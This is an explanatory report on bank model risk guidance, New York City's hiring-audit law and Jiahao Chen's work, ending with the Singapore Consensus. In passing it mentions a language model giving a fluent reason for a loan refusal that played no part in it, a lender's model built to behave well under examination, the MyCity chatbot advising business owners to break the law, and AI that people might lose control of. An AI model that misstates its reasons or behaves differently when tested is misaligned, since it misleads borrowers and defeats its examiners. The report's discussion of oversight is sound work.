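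Most of the challenges are smaller if the bank uses a model simple enough to read directly. The Dutch mortgage models that Kuiper and colleagues describe were logistic regressions with about 10 to 15 inputs, and the banks saw little difficulty in explaining them. Generative AI is harder to explain, because a language model asked why it refused a loan can fluently give a reason that played no part in the refusal. Regulation B requires the bank to give the actual reason.

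### How banks control their models

A bank also needs people who can check the model itself and stop its use, which banks call model risk management. For 15 years the main US standard was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model can do harm because it contains errors or, even if it is sound, because someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

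When a bank has a new model that estimates whether card applicants will default, for example, it first enters the model in an inventory of all its models, with its purpose, inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of its checks. The inventory also shows which other models depend on the new one, since an error in it can spread to them.

The developers write down what the model is for, why they chose its method and data, and where it performs badly. They test it on extreme inputs as well as ordinary ones. The documentation must be detailed enough that someone who has never seen the model can understand how it works and what it assumes.

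People with no stake in the model's approval then validate it. They examine the design and the evidence for it, change inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and compare the model with alternatives. They might find that the developers used only data from years of low unemployment, and limit the model's use until they have tested it on data from a recession.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank has to find out why and may have to rebuild the model. The bank also tracks how often loan officers overrule the model. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision, especially if the officers turn out to be right. Under the 2011 guidance, banks reviewed every model at least once a year.

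These controls work only if the people checking a model can force changes. Under the guidance, this "effective challenge" depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need to know enough to criticise the model, and their pay should not depend on approving it. Control staff must have the authority to restrict a model, and the bank should reject one whose flaws are too severe to fix. Internal auditors check that the whole process works, without repeating it.

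### The 2026 replacement

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but asks for less:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
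| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | If data or other limits prevent validation, with extra controls | Also for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

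SR 26-2 still covers credit models built from decision trees or ordinary neural networks, because it excludes only generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that validators may find "interpretability measures" more practical. Those measures include the methods whose weaknesses Chen and Storchan described, so validators who rely on them also need to check how stable the explanations are.

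Chen and Storchan wrote little about model risk management. They remarked that SR 11-7 was ten years old and predated the rapid growth of deep learning, but did not propose a new version. They also argued that the age of financial regulation had hindered enforcement, citing New York's investigation of the Apple Card, which some customers had accused of giving wives worse terms than their husbands. The investigators found no violation, because differences in the spouses' credit reports explained the different terms, but they called for stronger and more modern lending laws. The example is therefore better evidence for reform than for the claim about enforcement.

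### Is an AI system a model?

Much of SR 11-7 would apply to AI without changes. Even if a bank cannot see inside its AI systems, it can list them, make someone responsible for each, and have independent staff test them, with the power to reject them. In its 2011 guidance, the OCC already covered models bought from vendors who keep their code secret, and told banks to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. A bank that rents a language model is in much the same position. Harker (2026) similarly argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now.

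The objection is that many AI systems aren't models in the required sense. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's reply or an agent's payment is not one. A general-purpose system has no single purpose to validate it for, and it may give different answers to the same question. Its vendor may update it before the bank finishes testing the previous version. Banks already found the approval of ordinary models slow. An interviewee told Kuiper and colleagues that the first bank to use a new AI method for credit risk should expect approval to take at least 18 months.

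The objection is strong for a general office assistant but weaker for lending. If a language model recommends which applicants to approve, the bank can compare its recommendations with repayment, at least for the people who got loans, and can test for gaps between groups. The 2011 guidance also said that methods outside its definition should have rigorous controls. If a bank now replaces decision trees with a language model for a credit decision, the new model falls outside the scope of SR 26-2, even though it is harder to check, and the bank is left to choose suitable controls.

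The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology is changing, not to a belief that such tools need no governance. On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order, and lists credit decisions among its uses. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple, so a basic agent that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

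The OCC's framework offers useful principles from model risk management that banks may adapt to systems that change often or give variable answers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain.

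State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

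## What has Chen done as an auditor, a city official and a contributor to AI safety priorities?

After leaving JPMorgan in October 2021, Chen tried to bring bank-style checks to hiring, first at a startup called Parity Technologies and then as an independent consultant. Banks employ people to check their models, and government examiners check the banks, but most employers that screen job applicants with software have neither kind of check.

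### Parity Technologies

Chen was Parity's chief technology officer and, by Chen's own account, one of its founders. The company was already operating in September 2021, a month before the start date on Chen's Peerlist profile. At Parity, Chen developed new ways to manage the risks of employment decision systems, according to the biography published by SCAI. The same passage appears on Chen's company website, so this claim is also Chen's own account.

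Parity drew heavily on banking practices. In *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270*, its chief executive, Liz O'Sullivan (2021), urged NIST, the federal standards agency, to learn from SR 11-7 when writing guidance on AI bias. She noted that developers must rework a bank's model if it fails any of its reviews, which can add months.

O'Sullivan also warned that errors in inferred race can make a model that disadvantages a minority appear to favour it. Popular software for removing bias often fails in practice, because a correction tuned to one dataset may not work on new people. The letter cites at least eight papers by Chen and various co-authors, but the Parity team signed it collectively.

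Parity also audited Beamery, a company that sells hiring software. Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias* describes the method. Parity first asked whether machine learning suited the task. It then interviewed people who built, used or were affected by the system, partly because a recruiter who reviews the software's suggestions can add their own biases. It examined the model last, testing each input for correlation with protected groups and checking the training data, the test data and the predictions about real candidates.

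Parity finished the audit in November 2022, two months after Chen started another company. Neither firm's account of the audit mentions Chen. Beamery (2022) offered its customers a summary.

### Responsible AI LLC

Chen founded Responsible AI LLC in September 2022 to advise regulated industries such as finance, employment, education and healthcare. Its services include audits, help with building compliant systems and expert testimony, according to the company's *About Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC* page. Its clients include sovereign wealth funds, startups, nonprofits and government agencies, according to its *About Jiahao* page. That page also names organisations that have sought Chen's expertise, including the CFPB, NIST, Britain's data protection regulator and Beamery, but doesn't describe what Chen did for them. Neither page describes a particular audit.

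The company defines responsible AI systems as ones whose builders and operators consider the needs of multiple stakeholders. Chen argues that goals such as fairness, privacy and explainability often conflict, so somebody has to manage the trade-offs for as long as the system is in use. For instance, a job applicant may want a detailed explanation of a rejection, while the software's vendor wants to keep its method secret. Many organisations instead treat these goals as a checklist to complete before launch.

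This is more realistic than a checklist, but it doesn't settle whose needs should prevail. A company could consult everyone and still decide in its own favour. Sometimes the law settles this, for example by giving refused borrowers a right to specific reasons, whatever the lender prefers.

### Local Law 144

New York City created a market for audits of hiring software by passing Local Law 144 in 2021. The law forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law was the first of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city postponed enforcement from January to July 2023 while it finished the rules.

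The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, investigators of employment discrimination often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

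The demographic disparity in this example is 10 percentage points. The two measures can give very different impressions, as the psychologist Fred Oswald pointed out in a comment published in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022):

| Selection rates | Demographic disparity | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 | Yes |
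| 95% and 76% | 19 points | 0.80 | No |

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still be liable under other discrimination laws. The required calculations cover sex, race/ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. The rules cover a tool if, for example, the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. The New York Civil Liberties Union objected that an employer could use two tools, weight them equally and avoid the law for both. The city kept that wording in the final rules.

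### Chen's advice on the rules

Chen commented on the draft rules in October 2022 and January 2023. Several vendors of hiring software and a law firm had already asked Chen for advice on complying, so Chen had a business interest in the rules as well as expertise. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion and that job seekers were missing from it.

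In the first comment, Chen argued against writing the four-fifths rule into the regulations. A California commission had picked 80% in 1971 as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. The rule was meant to help officials choose cases to investigate, and courts have since found that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove discrimination. Chen recommended allowing several measures and requiring tests of statistical significance.

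For example, the city's second draft included a made-up audit in which a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving an impact ratio of 0.789. Chen (2023) warned that a naive auditor might report this as a sign of discrimination, although 17 people are too few to tell. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been about 0.90. Even a tool that gave these women the same 52% chance as the most-selected group would pick 7 or fewer of them about a quarter of the time.

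Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an audit reports that a category had only one applicant and that the employer hired none, anyone who knows that person learns the result. Chen suggested leaving out very small categories or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures.

The final rules let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Several others had raised the same concern, so there is no reason to credit Chen in particular. The change only partly addresses the concern, because the published summary must still give the number of applicants in the omitted category and their selection rate.

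Chen's more fundamental objection was that a useless tool can pass an audit. An employer that hires by tossing a coin will have impact ratios close to 1, because a coin toss selects each group at about the same rate. Chen wanted auditors to check that a tool's data can predict who will do the job well. This is hard to check because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down.

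The argument is sound, but Chen overstated the comparison with lending. According to the letter, fair lending rules would stop a bank from refusing credit because of the colour of an applicant's car. Even before the 2026 change, however, ECOA forbade irrelevant criteria only if they harmed a protected class.

A tool can also pass because its biases in different jobs cancel out. Parity gave the example of software that works fairly for nursing jobs but discriminates in engineering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool selects 60% of women and 40% of men for nursing, and 20% of women and 40% of men for engineering. If equal numbers of women apply for each, the tool selects 40% of each sex overall and gets a perfect ratio of 1. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers, which makes such biases easier to miss.

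To find such problems, an auditor needs the code and training data, which the vendor usually has, and the records of who applied and who got hired, which the employer has. Many of those records lack race or sex, because applicants may decline to give them. Chen pointed out that people who fear stigma are especially likely to decline, so the gaps are not random. Using BISG to fill them causes the errors that Chen and colleagues described in 2019. Parity thought BISG especially unsuitable for New York, where people of different races with the same surname often share a postcode.

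Chen also doubted that auditors would be independent in practice. The draft barred auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor. A strict reading of that rule could exclude anyone who charges a fee. Under a looser reading, a client could restrict the tests, approve the report before publication or keep bad results confidential through its lawyers. Chen called this "ethics-washing" and recommended that the city employ its own auditors to check the private ones, as bank supervisors do.

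### Weak enforcement

Later evidence supports that recommendation. State auditors examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of potential non-compliance, while the state auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

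The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the state comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to expose these employers, because applicants who don't know that software screened them won't know to complain, so the law puts the most pressure on employers who already follow it.

This may change. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement of the city's consumer and worker protection laws in general.

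### Running the city's AI plan

In mid-January 2024, Chen became New York City's director of AI and machine learning, in its Office of Technology and Innovation. The city had advertised the job a year earlier but did not announce the appointment. City & State's *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?* reports that the city first mentioned Chen about two months later, in a press release about its AI Action Plan. The previous mayor, Bill de Blasio, also had an AI director, but Eric Adams's administration described the job as new and suggested it would carry more power.

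Chen's job was to manage the Action Plan, which Adams had published in October 2023. The plan has 37 actions across seven initiatives, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). They include helping agencies understand and use AI, setting up oversight and consulting the public. By the time the city appointed Chen in March 2024, it had also published AI principles, guidance on generative AI and the members of an outside advisory network. No public record shows how much of this work Chen did.

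Chen discussed the problems of the job that spring at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Young Professionals Briefing*, speaking in a personal capacity. Chen was struck by how often governments buy technology instead of building it. AI governance researchers generally assume that an organisation can inspect its own models, but a city agency usually gets a product whose vendor won't reveal how it works. The agency then has to rely on the sales pitch and the contract, including its terms on who is liable if the product fails.

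Bias testing poses the same dilemma in hiring as in lending, because hiding applicants' sex from the software also hides it from the tester. The software may still infer it from a CV that mentions a women's lacrosse team, or from patterns that no human would notice, such as a choice of font.

Chen also worried about agencies reusing data and systems for new purposes. Singapore collected contact-tracing data to control COVID-19, and the police later used some of it to investigate crimes. A recommendation system might be harmless for choosing music but not for telling residents which benefits to apply for.

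Chen said that agencies need to do more checking as AI produces more output. New York must offer services in ten languages besides English, and AI could translate far more material than human translators can. But staff who don't speak a language can't tell whether the translation is right. Chen recalled a road sign whose Welsh text meant "I am out of the office", because officials had mistaken a translator's automatic reply for the translation. An agency that replaces call centre workers with a chatbot may similarly need to hire people to check the chatbot's answers.

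The city's MyCity chatbot, which launched before Chen arrived, illustrates the risk. It advised business owners to break the law. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and shut it down in 2026, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

By July 2026 the Action Plan was still unfinished, and it was unclear whether Mamdani would keep it. The city had also missed a June deadline for opening an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to assess the tools that agencies use and handle complaints from the public. The budget includes $1.4 million for six employees. In an August report, the state comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). State auditors had found the same weakness in the enforcement of Local Law 144.

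It is unclear whether Chen still holds the post. Mamdani appointed Lisa Gelobter to head the technology office in February 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Key Appointments to Three City Agencies and Offices* (2026). Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer, then became a senior adviser on technology, according to City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy*. Neither that article nor City & State's longer report in July mentions Chen, but both focus on more senior officials.

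### The Singapore Consensus

Chen also took part in international discussions of AI safety at the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, which Chen attended as the owner of Responsible AI LLC. The conference biography lists no specific contribution.

The next conference, on April 26, 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries and led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A planning committee drafted the document and revised it after feedback. It lists Chen as an individual contributor from New York's technology office, which shows that Chen participated but not that Chen wrote or endorsed any particular passage.

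The Consensus divides AI safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how serious a harm is. Development means building systems that are trustworthy, reliable and secure. Control means monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Much of the document concerns AI more powerful than a credit model or a CV screener, including systems that people might lose control of.

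The priorities closest to Chen's work are in risk assessment. They include better methods and benchmarks for auditing AI systems, and the science of measurement, so that tests give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to. Chen's coin-flip example shows how an audit can fail to measure what matters. The impact ratio correctly shows that a coin treats groups equally, but it doesn't measure whether the coin picks good employees. A safety test can fail in the same way if a model scores well because it has seen the questions before.

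The Consensus also calls for secure ways to give outside testers deeper access to AI systems. Developers don't want to hand over their models because competitors or criminals might steal them, but testers who can only send questions and read the answers may miss a lot. Chen and Storchan described a version of this problem in 2021, when they warned that a lender could build a model to behave well under examination. A secure testing facility could let an outsider inspect the model without being able to copy it.

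Better access would not make the testers independent. A developer that opens its model to auditors could still choose which one to pay or insist on approving the report, problems Chen had warned New York about with hiring tools. The Consensus is also a research agenda, so it does not oblige any company to give testers access. A second edition followed in 2026 and does not list Chen as a contributor.
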